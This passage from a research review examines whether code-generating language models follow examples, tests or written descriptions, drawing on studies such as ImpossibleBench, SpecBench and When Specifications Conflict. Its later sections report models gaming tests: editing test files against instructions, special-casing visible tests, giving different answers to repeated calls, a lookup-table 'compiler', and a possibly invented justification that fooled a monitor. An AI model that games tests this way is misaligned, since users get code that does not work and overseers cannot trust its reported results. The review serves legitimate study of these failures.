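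Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with three models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add EvalPlus's tests to HumanEval and MBPP. The hidden tests differed from the examples in the prompts. In each row of the table, the same model revised the descriptions and wrote the programs.

| Model and dataset | Descriptions changed | Pass@1 on changed descriptions | Pass@1 on whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
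| DeepSeek-V3, HumanEval+ | 33 of 164 | 45.76% → 66.57% | 87.80% → 91.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3, MBPP+ | 73 of 378 | 37.67% → 52.05% | 79.37% → 82.14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, HumanEval+ | 34 of 164 | 43.86% → 59.12% | 84.39% → 87.74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, MBPP+ | 64 of 378 | 40.00% → 58.12% | 79.16% → 82.31% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 65 of 164 | 58.17% → 72.30% | 82.02% → 87.62% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 120 of 378 | 52.69% → 60.03% | 78.23% → 80.56% |

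On the descriptions that SpecFix changed, pass@1 rose by an average of 15 percentage points. Jia and colleagues report the average relative improvement, 33.66%. Over the whole benchmarks, pass@1 rose by an average of 3.6 points. They describe this gain as an absolute 4.3%, but that figure is also relative.

SpecFix uses no information from the user beyond the original prompt, so the improvement suggests that the examples contained useful information that the models had not used in their first programs. Part of the gain could have come from clearer wording, but an experiment with GPT-4o on HumanEval+ indicates that the examples mattered more. Reducing disagreement between programs improved pass@1 by 0.9%, while improving agreement with the examples raised it by 4.2%. Doing both raised it by 6.8%.

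Revised descriptions also helped models other than the one that revised them, by 9.6% on average. But DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse on HumanEval+ descriptions that either of the other models had revised.

Jia and colleagues compared SpecFix with µFix, which leaves the description unchanged and has the model work out how each example's input leads to its output. On the 33 HumanEval+ descriptions that SpecFix changed for DeepSeek-V3, µFix raised pass@1 from 45.76% to 54.34%, compared with 66.57% for SpecFix. On the 65 that SpecFix changed for GPT-4o, µFix raised pass@1 from 58.17% to 63.81%, compared with 72.30%. The models could therefore get some of the missing information by analysing the examples, but they did better when the description stated it.

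The results do not include the example consistency of the original descriptions across the benchmarks. SpecFix changed 24% of descriptions overall, but that figure includes cases where only some of the programs failed an example or where the programs only disagreed with each other. We therefore cannot tell how often a model behaved as DeepSeek-V3 did with the repeated connections.

### Ignoring an example or drawing the wrong rule from it

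A third task from Jia and colleagues shows how a model can analyze an example and still get the wrong answer. The task asks for the surface area of a pyramid from its base and height, without specifying whether the height is vertical or measured along the slope. For a square base with sides of 3 and a height of 4, the area is 3² + 2 × 3 × 4 = 33 if 4 is the slant height. If 4 is the vertical height, the slant height is about 4.27 and the area is about 34.6.

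The stated example fits a reading of "height" as slant height, but every program sampled from DeepSeek-V3 failed it. With µFix, the model's output noted that its result differed slightly from the expected one and attributed the difference to rounding. The model took the example into account but kept its reading of "height".

Studies that classify coding errors cover many more cases, but they rarely separate ignored examples from misunderstood ones. In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined Python and Java programs that GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote for 2,268 questions, using prompts that included input-output examples. They attributed 56.19% of the mistakes to misleading wording in the question and 21.26% to poor input-output examples.

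The researchers found the mistakes behind the 21.26% figure by collecting programs that passed the examples in the prompt but failed other tests. The models had typically inferred a rule that was too narrow, or had too few examples to infer the right one. Because these programs agree with their examples, the figure does not measure how often models ignore examples, and the programs are not evidence for the second view.

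Tasks with misleading wording provide better evidence for this view. One HumanEval task, `same_chars`, asks whether two words "have the same characters". The model counted how often each letter occurred and required the counts to match, as if the task were to detect anagrams. But HumanEval's examples include `same_chars('abcd', 'dddddddabc')` with the result `True`, which rules out that reading. Wang and colleagues found the same mistake in a program written by StarCoder, an older model. The program sorted the letters of both words and compared the results.

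Chen, Yu and colleagues rephrased the description as "the same set of unique characters", and the model then passed every test. They reasonably concluded that the wording was at fault. The original examples also gave the model enough information to correct its misreading, but it did not do so.

A function's name can also suggest a familiar reading. In another of their tasks, a function called `remove_duplicates` had to remove every element that appeared more than once. GPT-4 kept one copy of each, as in the task about repeated connections. It wrote the correct program when they gave the function a more explicit name.

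The researchers tested a suspected cause by changing that part of the prompt and asking for a new program, and they accepted the explanation if the program passed all the tests. This method has a weakness, because more than one change might have worked. A clearer description repaired `same_chars`, but a more prominent example might have done so too. The percentages therefore depend partly on which explanation they tried.

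Some programs contradict an example because of a coding error rather than a familiar reading of the description. The HumanEval function `is_bored` counts sentences that begin with the word "I", and its prompt gives 1 as the answer for "The sky is blue. The sun is shining. I love this weather". One Python program tried to split the text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, but used a form of the `split` command that works in Java and not in Python. The text stayed in one piece, beginning with "The", so the program would have returned 0. Chen, Yu and colleagues attribute this to incorrect knowledge of the command.

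Wang and colleagues report a different mistake on the same task. GPT-4 split the text correctly but counted every sentence beginning with the letter "I", which would include one beginning with "It". The stated example contains no such sentence, so the program returns the right answer for it, and the mistake does not show that GPT-4 ignored the example.

They also found a program that may reflect an accidental pattern in the examples. The task was to decide whether a number is the product of three primes. InCoder, a small model from 2022, wrote a function that returned `True` for any multiple of 3 below 100. This rule has little to do with the task, but it gives the right answers for 5, 10 and 30. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a superficial association between the tests in the prompt and an irrelevant solution.

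Neither study reports how many of the wrong programs fail the examples in their prompts. Wang and colleagues divide their 557 wrong programs into those that failed every test and those that failed only some, which is a different distinction. *CodeMind* gives a more direct count, with 38 of 408 programs missing their example, but it does not investigate why each one failed.

### When the problem is too hard

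When a model's code contradicts the examples, a simpler explanation is often that the model could not solve the problem. A programming contestant who does not know the right algorithm will usually fail the examples, however carefully they read them.

The contest results fit this explanation well. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned first in Jha and Jha's experiment, it passed the public tests on 91.4% of easy problems, 70.5% of medium ones and 28.6% of hard ones. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 61.9% to 39.0% and then 9.5%. A general tendency to ignore examples would not by itself make pass rates fall so steeply with difficulty.

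*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) provides more direct evidence because in one condition it gave models, including GPT-5 and o3, a correct explanation of how to solve each problem. Wrong answers were the most common type of failure in every condition, but most models failed noticeably less often when they had the explanation. Many of the original failures must therefore have come from not knowing the method.

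Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, used GPT-4.1 to classify failed attempts by coding agents that could write and run programs in a terminal. Inefficient algorithms accounted for 19.3% of the failures, missing mathematical insights for 6.7%, and fundamental misunderstandings of the problem for only 0.9%. This suggests that misreading is rarely the final obstacle for an agent on a contest problem. It is weaker evidence about a model's first program, because an agent that runs the examples can discover and correct a misreading.

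However, difficulty cannot explain the repeated connections. Keeping only the connections that appear once is about as easy as deleting the extra copies, and DeepSeek-V3 did it reliably when the description specified this. Difficulty cannot explain `same_chars` either, because the correct program is shorter than the one that counts letters. In both cases the model could write the correct program and had an example that required it, but it followed the more familiar reading.

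Such cases show that the behaviour occurs, and Jia and colleagues' results suggest that it affects more than a handful of tasks. But the researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common the behaviour is. AlphaCode's 99% and o3-mini's 36% do not measure this either, because both figures combine ignored examples with problems the models could not solve. A better estimate would come from easy tasks with two plausible readings, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the example's output.

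## The view that capable models put tests above the description

*When Specifications Conflict* reports an experiment on code that is close to this design. It uses easy tasks in two versions that differ in one detail. The description states that detail explicitly, and the visible tests require the opposite, so no ordinary program can satisfy both. The models' programs should follow the description if the models overlook tests, and the tests if the models put them first.

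### Descriptions against tests

The researchers sampled 200 tasks from the hand-checked part of MBPP. For each task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept the original rule, proposed a second one that changed a single detail, such as whether a limit is inclusive or whether the first or last of several tied items is chosen, and wrote a reference program for each rule. The researchers ran both programs on nine inputs to get the expected outputs, and used three inputs for visible tests and six for hidden tests. They kept a pair of rules only if each program passed its own tests and failed the other program's. This left 67 pairs.

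In the running example, one description would ask for the first index of the largest value and the other for the last. A conflicting prompt could pair "if several values tie, return the first index" with `assert largest_index([4, 9, 9, 1]) == 2`.

Each pair of rules had four prompts. Two combined the description of the first rule with tests for the second, and two did the reverse. Within each combination, one prompt put the description first and the other put the tests first. No prompt specified which source to trust. Twelve models each wrote 268 programs, one per prompt.

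The hidden tests determined which source a program had followed. If it passed the hidden tests for the rule in the visible tests and failed those for the rule in the description, it had followed the tests. The main result is

`test rate = followed tests / (followed tests + followed description)`

| Model | Test rate | Passed only the visible tests | Failed to run or was unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
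| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.1% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 94.0% | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.7% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.3% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69.3% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 67.9% | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.6% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.7% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 28.2% | 1.1% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 17.4% | 1.5% | 5.6% |
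| Gemma-3-4B | 16.5% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

The last two columns are shares of all 268 programs.

Because the researchers swapped the rules, a model that always wrote the more familiar version would have a test rate of 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 97.1%, so it must have usually followed the tests even when they required the less familiar rule and the description stated the familiar one. This is hard to reconcile with the second view, at least for strong models that receive their examples as asserts. Gemma-3-4B and GPT-4.1-nano usually wrote what the description asked for, which contradicted the tests. This resembles the failures in the previous section, but here the models were following an explicit instruction, while there they filled a gap with a default reading.

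To count as following the tests, a program also had to give the right outputs on six inputs the model had not seen, so the models must have worked out the rule behind the three visible tests. The first view is that models can do this. The two views are compatible here, because a model can infer a rule from examples and then put that rule above the description.

Special-casing seems to have been uncommon. At most 6% of any model's programs passed the visible tests but failed both sets of hidden tests. But that count misses one kind of special-casing. A program that returns 2 for `[4, 9, 9, 1]` and the first index for everything else would pass the description's hidden tests, so it would count as following the description. Claude Opus 4.8 cannot have written many of these, because only 2.9% of its classified programs followed the description.

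Test rate is less closely linked to capability than the two ends of the table suggest. The four models with test rates below 35% are all fairly old or small, and the other eight are all above 57%. But GPT-5-nano has a higher test rate than three more recent OpenAI models. Some models also ran at a high reasoning setting and others at the default, so the comparison doesn't separate general ability from the amount of reasoning done on each task.

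### Examples in mathematics, logic and medicine

The same researchers found nearly the reverse preference outside programming. Their mathematical benchmark has 550 conflicts between two functions of the same kind, such as 9*x* − 23 and 9*x* − 27. A prompt might describe one function in words and give ten input-output pairs for the other. The model must then find the value at a new input. At *x* = −15, the first function gives −158 and the second −162, so the answer shows which source the model followed. As in the code experiment, the researchers swapped the functions and the order of presentation.

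Models followed the description in words rather than the examples in 77.80% of the responses that matched one of the two functions. They followed an equation over the examples in 93.04% of responses, and a mixture of words and notation over the examples in 93.27%. They also followed equations over plain words in 87.45% of responses, which puts exact notation first in the ranking and examples last.

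Models varied widely around these averages. When the examples conflicted with a plain-language description, GPT-5.4-nano followed the examples in 55.64% of responses and Llama-3.3-70B in only 2.98%. Within each of the three model families tested, the more capable versions followed examples more often. For linear functions and simple number sequences, where a few input-output pairs reveal the rule, models followed the examples almost as often as the description, and sometimes more often. They followed the examples much less often for graph and matrix problems.

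Models also favored the description when the examples left no rule to work out, so the difficulty of working out a rule can't be the whole reason for the preference. In 100 conflicts between logical expressions, a formula disagreed with a truth table, which lists the output for every possible input. Models only had to look up the answer in the table, but they followed the formula in 87.96% of responses. When a description of a logic circuit conflicted with a truth table, every DeepSeek and GPT model followed the description more than 95% of the time, while the two Llama models showed no clear preference.

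The medical experiment used 166 conflicts based on age and kidney-function thresholds from US drug labels. All nine models again followed every form of text more often than the examples, which they followed in 0.4% to 38.5% of responses.

But the medical examples may not have contained enough information. In the conflict the researchers print, one rule allows a drug from age 12 and the other from age 17, and the question is about a 14-year-old. In the examples for the second rule, the drug is suitable at 21 and 27 but not at 13. These fit any minimum age from 14 to 21, so a model could answer "yes" for the 14-year-old without contradicting them. All nine models also leaned towards the stricter rule, whichever form it took, so caution influenced the answers.

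The researchers also repeated the mathematical experiment with two models and allowed them to answer "uncertain". DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 5.95% of trials and GPT-5-nano in 17.45%. GPT-5-nano gave this answer in 64.18% of conflicts between an equation and a mixture of words and notation, but in only 1.59% of conflicts between plain words and examples, even though it had no settled preference between those two sources and followed the examples about half the time when it had to choose.

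### Why tests may carry more authority than demonstrations

The same model follows examples more often when they are tests. Llama-3.3-70B followed them 2.98% of the time in mathematics and 34.7% in code, GPT-5-nano 49.63% and 85.7%, and GPT-5.4-nano 55.64% and 67.9%. Part of the contrast between code and mathematics could still come from the choice of models, since the two with the highest test rates were not in the mathematical experiment.

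One likely reason is that the conflict is more visible in code. The mathematical examples never include the input in the question, so no example directly contradicts an answer that follows the description, but in the code experiment a program that follows the description will fail an assert printed in the prompt. The model also has less to infer in the code task, because it needs the tests for only one detail, such as which of two tied items wins, and the description supplies the rest of the function.

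These reasons do not explain the results with truth tables, which stated the answer explicitly and required no inference. The difference may arise because programmers normally treat a failed assert as a sign that the code is wrong, while truth tables and lists of pairs in mathematics prompts do not serve as tests. The researchers did not present the same examples both as asserts and as ordinary demonstrations, so how much of the difference comes from this role is conjecture.

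Training could teach models to put tests above the description. Developers often train coding models by running the models' programs against tests and reinforcing the programs that pass. If the model can see all the tests, special-casing them earns the same reward as a correct solution. *Dr. Boot* (2025) describes this in a small model that learned from its own successful programs. When the prompts showed all three MBPP asserts, the model began to write a separate `if` statement for each one, so it scored impressively but no longer solved the tasks.

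The model that Austin and colleagues tested in 2021 had no such training, and it made much less use of tests. With no asserts in the prompt, it solved 43.2% of MBPP problems in at least one of 80 attempts. One assert raised this to 55.2%, but three raised it only to 58.4%. Austin and colleagues concluded that the model was mostly not using the asserts to reason about what the program should do. In one task, the asserts showed that a function for finding the most common words should return only the top four, in descending order. The model missed both requirements until a person pointed them out. The model usually made too little use of tests, so its special-casing of the Woodall number was an exception.

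As *Automatic Programming* (2024) explains, systems that search for programs can also overfit to their tests. Unlike a search guided only by examples, a language model also has the description, which gives it a basis for rejecting a program that special-cases the tests.

### ImpossibleBench

The code experiment in *When Specifications Conflict* gave models no instruction about priority. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) told models to put the description first and then measured how often they passed tests that contradicted it. They used 103 hard programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark, which involve fixing real faults in open-source Python projects.

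They made two impossible versions of each task. In a one-off version, they changed the expected output of one test. For example, one problem is to count the integers in a range that are divisible by *k* and have equal numbers of even and odd digits. For the range from 10 to 20 and *k* = 3, the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In a conflicting version, they kept the original test and added another that expected a different result from the same call, so an ordinary function cannot pass both.

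The models could see the tests, receive feedback on failures and submit up to ten times. The prompt included instructions to stop and explain the problem if a test was inconsistent with the description, not to fit their code to that test, and not to change any tests. Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating, so the ideal score is zero.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The instruction to put the description first therefore worked well on short, self-contained problems and poorly on large projects. More capable models generally passed more of the impossible SWE-bench tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

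The 76% may overstate how often GPT-5 knowingly disregarded the description. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests, and kept a SWE-bench alteration only if the project's original fix failed the new test. This shows that the test disagrees with the original fix, but not necessarily with the description. For example, if a bug report does not specify the wording of an error message, an altered test could require different wording from the original, and a program that used it would count as cheating without contradicting the report. The tests in the conflicting tasks contradict one another, which avoids this problem, so 54% is the safer figure.

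Some of the altered tests were also faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark and removed 16% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 19% of the conflicting ones because their altered test files would not compile, used undefined names or lacked a necessary file. A model that repaired such a file to make it run could have been counted as cheating. The paper removed only one LiveCodeBench task from each version.

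### How the models passed impossible tests

Zhong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 to classify the passing attempts. In some, the model edited the test files despite the instruction not to. In others, it special-cased the tests, changed how its program's values compared with other values, or made a function give different answers to repeated calls. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mainly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI models mostly special-cased the tests.

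This is quite different from the MBPP experiment, where a model could follow the tests by writing a sensible function with a different rule. A function that returns two different answers to the same call has no use except to pass the tests.

Researchers cannot always tell whether a model recognised the conflict. In one task, a database component used an outdated setting name, and the description asked for the current name instead. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated name precedence and explained this as backward compatibility, a common and legitimate aim in software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A second model, asked to look for cheating, accepted the explanation. Monitoring models detected 42% to 65% of cheating attempts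 on SWE-bench and 86% to 89% on LiveCodeBench.

On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues found that models passed more impossible versions of easier tasks than of harder ones. Difficulty therefore does not explain the results either, since models that resorted to these methods because they couldn't solve the underlying problem should have used them more on hard tasks. The researchers suggest that a model needs to understand a complicated project before it can find even a shortcut.

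### Prompts, access to tests and a way to stop

Prompt wording had a very large effect. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest asked it to follow the specification and pass all tests, and the next asked only for a function that followed the specification. GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of these impossible tasks with either prompt. The strictest prompt, which the main experiment used, reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and o3's to 33%. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original, solvable problems.

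GPT-5 could therefore follow the description almost every time, but only when the prompt explicitly said what to do about a faulty test. Telling it just to follow the specification was not enough. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

Giving models a way to stop was more effective on SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues told them to submit a particular phrase if they found an error in the task. Submitting it ended the attempt and flagged it for human review. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The models already had instructions to stop and explain, but in the main experiment the system required them to continue for a fixed number of turns. Some of GPT-5's 54% may therefore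 reflect pressure to submit something rather than a firm preference for tests.

Averaged over all the models, repeated feedback raised the rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks only from 33% with a single submission to 38% with several. Hiding the tests brought the rate almost to zero, but also lowered scores on the original tasks, because models need some of the information in the tests to do legitimate work. Keeping the tests visible but read-only restored most of the lost performance and stopped the models from editing the tests, though the models could still special-case the test inputs.

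### Impossible tasks in system cards

In April 2026, Anthropic released a system card (a report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that card, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems when the prompt did not discourage cheating and on 20.0% when it did. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. If capability alone determined how strongly a model favours tests, Mythos Preview should have had the higher rates.

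These percentages are not directly comparable with the ImpossibleBench results. Zhong and colleagues note that Anthropic used impossible tasks to test Claude Opus 4.1 but did not disclose how it constructed or scored them. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is more informative because it uses the same evaluation for both models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in a large group of coding exercises used in training, cheating earned a reward at a rate of about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were far more common, occurring in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the exercises that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models.

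These training figures cover attempts to obtain answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task materials. A program that special-cases a visible test would not count, because it uses only what the prompt provides. The card also lists impossible tasks as a possible blind spot of its automated behavioural audit. The low rate of rewarded cheating is therefore not evidence that Mythos 5.1 would reject a test that contradicts the description.

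### SpecBench and tests that leave things out

Tests can take priority over a description without contradicting it. A model that works only until the visible tests pass may neglect requirements that the description states but the tests do not check. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *SpecBench*, using 30 large programming tasks that range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

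Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check features separately, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test uses all three in a single query. The specification already requires the combinations, so the hidden tests add no new demands. Zhao and colleagues define the gap for a program *c* as

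`gap(c) = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed`

They call this the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means achieving a high score in a way that does not achieve the intended goal.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. With Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Claude Code, the average gap between the two pass rates was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the system searched for improvements. Gaps were larger for bigger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, although size predicted it only weakly (*R*² = 0.21).

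The most extreme program was a supposed C compiler that stored the expected results for the visible tests and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The model wrote the lookup table, but the search procedure around the model discarded the real compiler because the table passed more visible tests. That procedure compared only test results and could not take the description into account.

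Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate pieces of code that passed their own tests but didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The agent had implemented each feature, so it's debatable whether this was reward hacking. It may have been trying only to pass the visible tests, or it may have tried to build the whole system and failed.

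Another experiment helps separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests for combinations of features and left the hidden tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agent could evidently make the features work together, but did so much less reliably when only the specification required it, which supports the idea that it was treating the visible tests as its goal. On the C compiler, however, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed, which suggests that those combinations were too hard for the agents.

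Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but in the MBPP experiment they generally followed tests more often. Both results make sense if stronger models are better at inferring what a test is meant to check. That ability would help a model write a program that works beyond the visible tests when the tests and description agree, and implement the rule in the tests when they disagree.

### When following the test is the right choice

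Following a test that conflicts with the description is not necessarily a mistake. Tests are often more precise than prose, and in the MBPP experiment the user had not said which source was correct. *When Specifications Conflict* therefore treats a preference for tests as neither good nor bad in itself, and recommends that systems decide from the context which to follow.

A simple calculation shows why a strong preference could be reasonable. Suppose that descriptions are wrong in 10% of requests and tests in 5%, and that these errors are independent. If exactly one of the two is wrong, the probability that the test is right is

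`(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68`

A programmer with no other information would then be right most often by always following the test, so a test rate of 97.1% would not be excessive, even though the test is right in only 68% of conflicts. If the error rates were reversed, the programmer should always follow the description. This could easily happen in a project whose tests haven't been updated since the requirements changed.

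A good programmer would also consider a test's content when deciding whether to follow it over the description. In the MBPP conflicts, the tests supported a coherent alternative rule that a user might well have wanted. A single altered output that fits no sensible rule looks much more like a typing error, and GPT-4 usually did not adopt the false outputs in *CodeMind*.

This defence does not apply to the main results of ImpossibleBench, because the prompt there told the model to follow the description and stop if a test was wrong. It does not cover special-casing either, because a user who meant the test wants its rule to apply to other inputs as well, and a user who meant the description does not want an exception for the test's input.

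## Whether higher accuracy shows that an example was understood

If adding an example raises a model's score, the example has changed some of the programs, but we can't tell from the score how it did so. In the running case, `largest_index([4, 9, 9, 1]) → 2` could help by showing which of two tied positions to return. It could also help just by showing that the function takes a list and returns a whole number, or by making the model more likely to reproduce a familiar solution from its training data. If the example helps only in those last two ways, the model has not learned the rule about ties from it.

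Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that, in test-driven prompting generally, when tests in a prompt improve the code, we cannot tell why from the improvement alone. The same doubt applies to the gains in *CodeMind*.

### Gains from format and recall

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models 148 hard tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python programming, with and without the grading tests. Providing the tests roughly doubled pass@1. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, rose from 23.6% to 54.7% when given all the tests, and to 42.6% when given about half.

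The researchers then read programs from more than 30 of the tasks. Most often, the models had used the tests to fill in details missing from the description. One description gave the data source as "a given URL or local file". Without tests, every model wrote a program that took an ordinary file path. With tests, the models wrote programs that took an address beginning with `file://`, because the tests used that form. In another task, the models copied the exact error message that the tests required. They needed this information, but copying it does not require working out a rule.

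Copying could also do harm. One task required an exception if a dictionary of countries was missing from the input. The model OpenCoder solved it when given half the tests but failed when given all of them. One of the additional tests contained an empty dictionary, and OpenCoder's new program used one as a default value, so it never raised the exception.

In *CodeSCM*, Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025) found signs that GPT-4 Turbo was recalling benchmark tasks. They replaced the function names in the prompts with a generic name, but the model still wrote the original name in 11.5% of HumanEval+ tasks and 7.2% of tasks in their version of MBPP+. It might have guessed some of these names from the descriptions, but it more likely knew many of them because the benchmarks were in its training data. If so, an example could help the model retrieve the matching solution.

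They also reworded examples without changing their meaning. In the running case, `assert largest_index([4, 9, 9, 1]) == 2` would become two asserts, one requiring a result of at least 2 and the other a result of at most 2. On MBPP+, removing the examples lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 12.28 percentage points, and rewording them lowered it by 6.26. For WizardCoder, an older open model, rewording the HumanEval+ examples lowered accuracy as much as removing them (12.20 points), though on MBPP+ rewording lowered it by only 0.75. A programmer would infer the same rule from either wording, so part of the benefit seems to have depended on the examples being written in their usual form.

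Researchers had already seen something similar in text classification, where each example in a prompt pairs a text with a label such as "positive". *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that even examples with incorrect labels produced significantly better results than no examples. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) attributes much of the benefit to the set of permitted answers and their format, which incorrect labels still convey.

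### One description, two sets of outputs

Liang and colleagues designed *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* to isolate the rule from these other influences. They write a description that allows two rules, then give the model the same description and the same inputs twice, changing only the outputs. For "Remove duplicates from a list", the two rules are:

| Rule | Visible input `[3, 1, 3, 2]` | Unseen input `[4, 2, 4, 1]` |
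|---|---|---|
| A: keep the order of first appearance | `[3, 1, 2]` | `[4, 2, 1]` |
| B: sort the values | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 4]` |

The model writes one program from the tests for A and another from the tests for B. It succeeds only if both programs follow their assigned rules on inputs that it has not seen. The researchers call this paired rule switching:

`switching rate = share of instances where the A program follows A and the B program follows B`

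A model that ignores the outputs gets the same information from both prompts, so it should write the same program both times. One program cannot follow both rules, so the model's switching rate will be zero. Information about format cannot raise the rate, because both prompts have the same format. Nor can a remembered solution, because it could match at most one of the rules.

The experiment has 20 families of rules, including the choice between tied maxima in the running case. Others concern whether a threshold includes values equal to it, which of the two middle values is the median of an even-length list, and whether a graph's connections run in one direction or both. Another concerns whether to keep one copy of a duplicated value or only values that occur once, which is the choice DeepSeek-V3 got wrong with the repeated connections.

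Each family has six sets of inputs, which makes 120 instances. The prompt shows three inputs, and the two rules disagree on all of them. To count as following a rule, a program must give that rule's output on 30 new inputs where the rules disagree. If the family also has inputs where the rules agree, the program must be right on up to ten of those too. A program that matches the visible outputs by coincidence is therefore unlikely to count.

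As a control, the researchers also stated each rule in words. If a model can write the program from a sentence such as "Choose the last such index" but fails when given tests that require the same thing, it cannot be because the model is unable to write the program.

The experiment was run three times on five open-weight models, four of them from Alibaba's Qwen series. The table shows the average percentage of instances in which each model followed the rule.

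| Model | A, no example | A, from tests | B, no example | B, from tests | Both, from tests | A / B, from words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.8 | 73.9 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 11.1 | 84.4 / 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 70.0 | 65.3 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 11.1 | 68.9 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.2 | 88.1 | 5.8 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 100.0 / 88.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0 | 92.5 | 25.0 | 66.9 | 60.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
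| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.4 | 95.6 | 14.7 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B followed both rules in 65.8% of instances when it had to infer them from tests, and in every instance when they were stated in words. So in about a third of instances, the model could write both programs but did not infer both rules from three clear examples. The two weakest models switched in only 11.1% of instances. DeepSeek-Coder's result is harder to interpret because the model often failed even when the rule was stated in words.

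In one duplicate-removal instance, Qwen3.6-27B wrote a loop that stored earlier values when given the tests for A, and `sorted(set(data))` when given the tests for B. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote `list(set(data))` both times. A Python set does not guarantee order, so this program followed neither rule on the unseen inputs.

### Why success on rule A proves little

Qwen3.5-9B followed rule A in 88.1% of instances when the tests required it, but it also followed rule A in 89.2% when it was given no example. Rule A was usually its default reading, so it could succeed without using the example outputs. Its result on rule B, 32.5%, is much better evidence of what the outputs contributed.

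An experiment that used only the tests for rule A would have made all five models look fairly reliable, since the lowest score on them was 65.3%. Ordinary benchmarks carry the same risk, because if their examples mostly fit the familiar reading, a model can agree with nearly all of them and still contradict the few that rule that reading out.

The tests for A had some effect on the stronger models. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 95.6%, because A was not its default reading in every family. For instance, in the family about counting a short string inside a longer one, rule A counts overlapping matches, while Python's built-in method counts only matches that don't overlap.

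The results for rule B also come close to measuring how often models contradict the examples they are given, which the contest problems couldn't show. The two rules give different outputs for every visible input, so a model that is shown tests for B but writes a program that follows A contradicts all three examples. Qwen2.5-Coder did this in 65.0% of instances. This strongly supports the second view, that models disregard examples in favor of a familiar reading, at least for a small model from 2024. For Qwen3.8-27B the rate is at most 29.7%, the share of its programs that failed rule B.

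Qwen3.8-27B's failures were also lopsided. Its scores in the separate runs imply that it failed to switch in 123 of 360 cases, and that exactly one of its two programs was right each time. In 107 of these, the program for B was wrong. A model that held on to one reading would produce this pattern, whereas a model confused by the task should sometimes have got both programs wrong.

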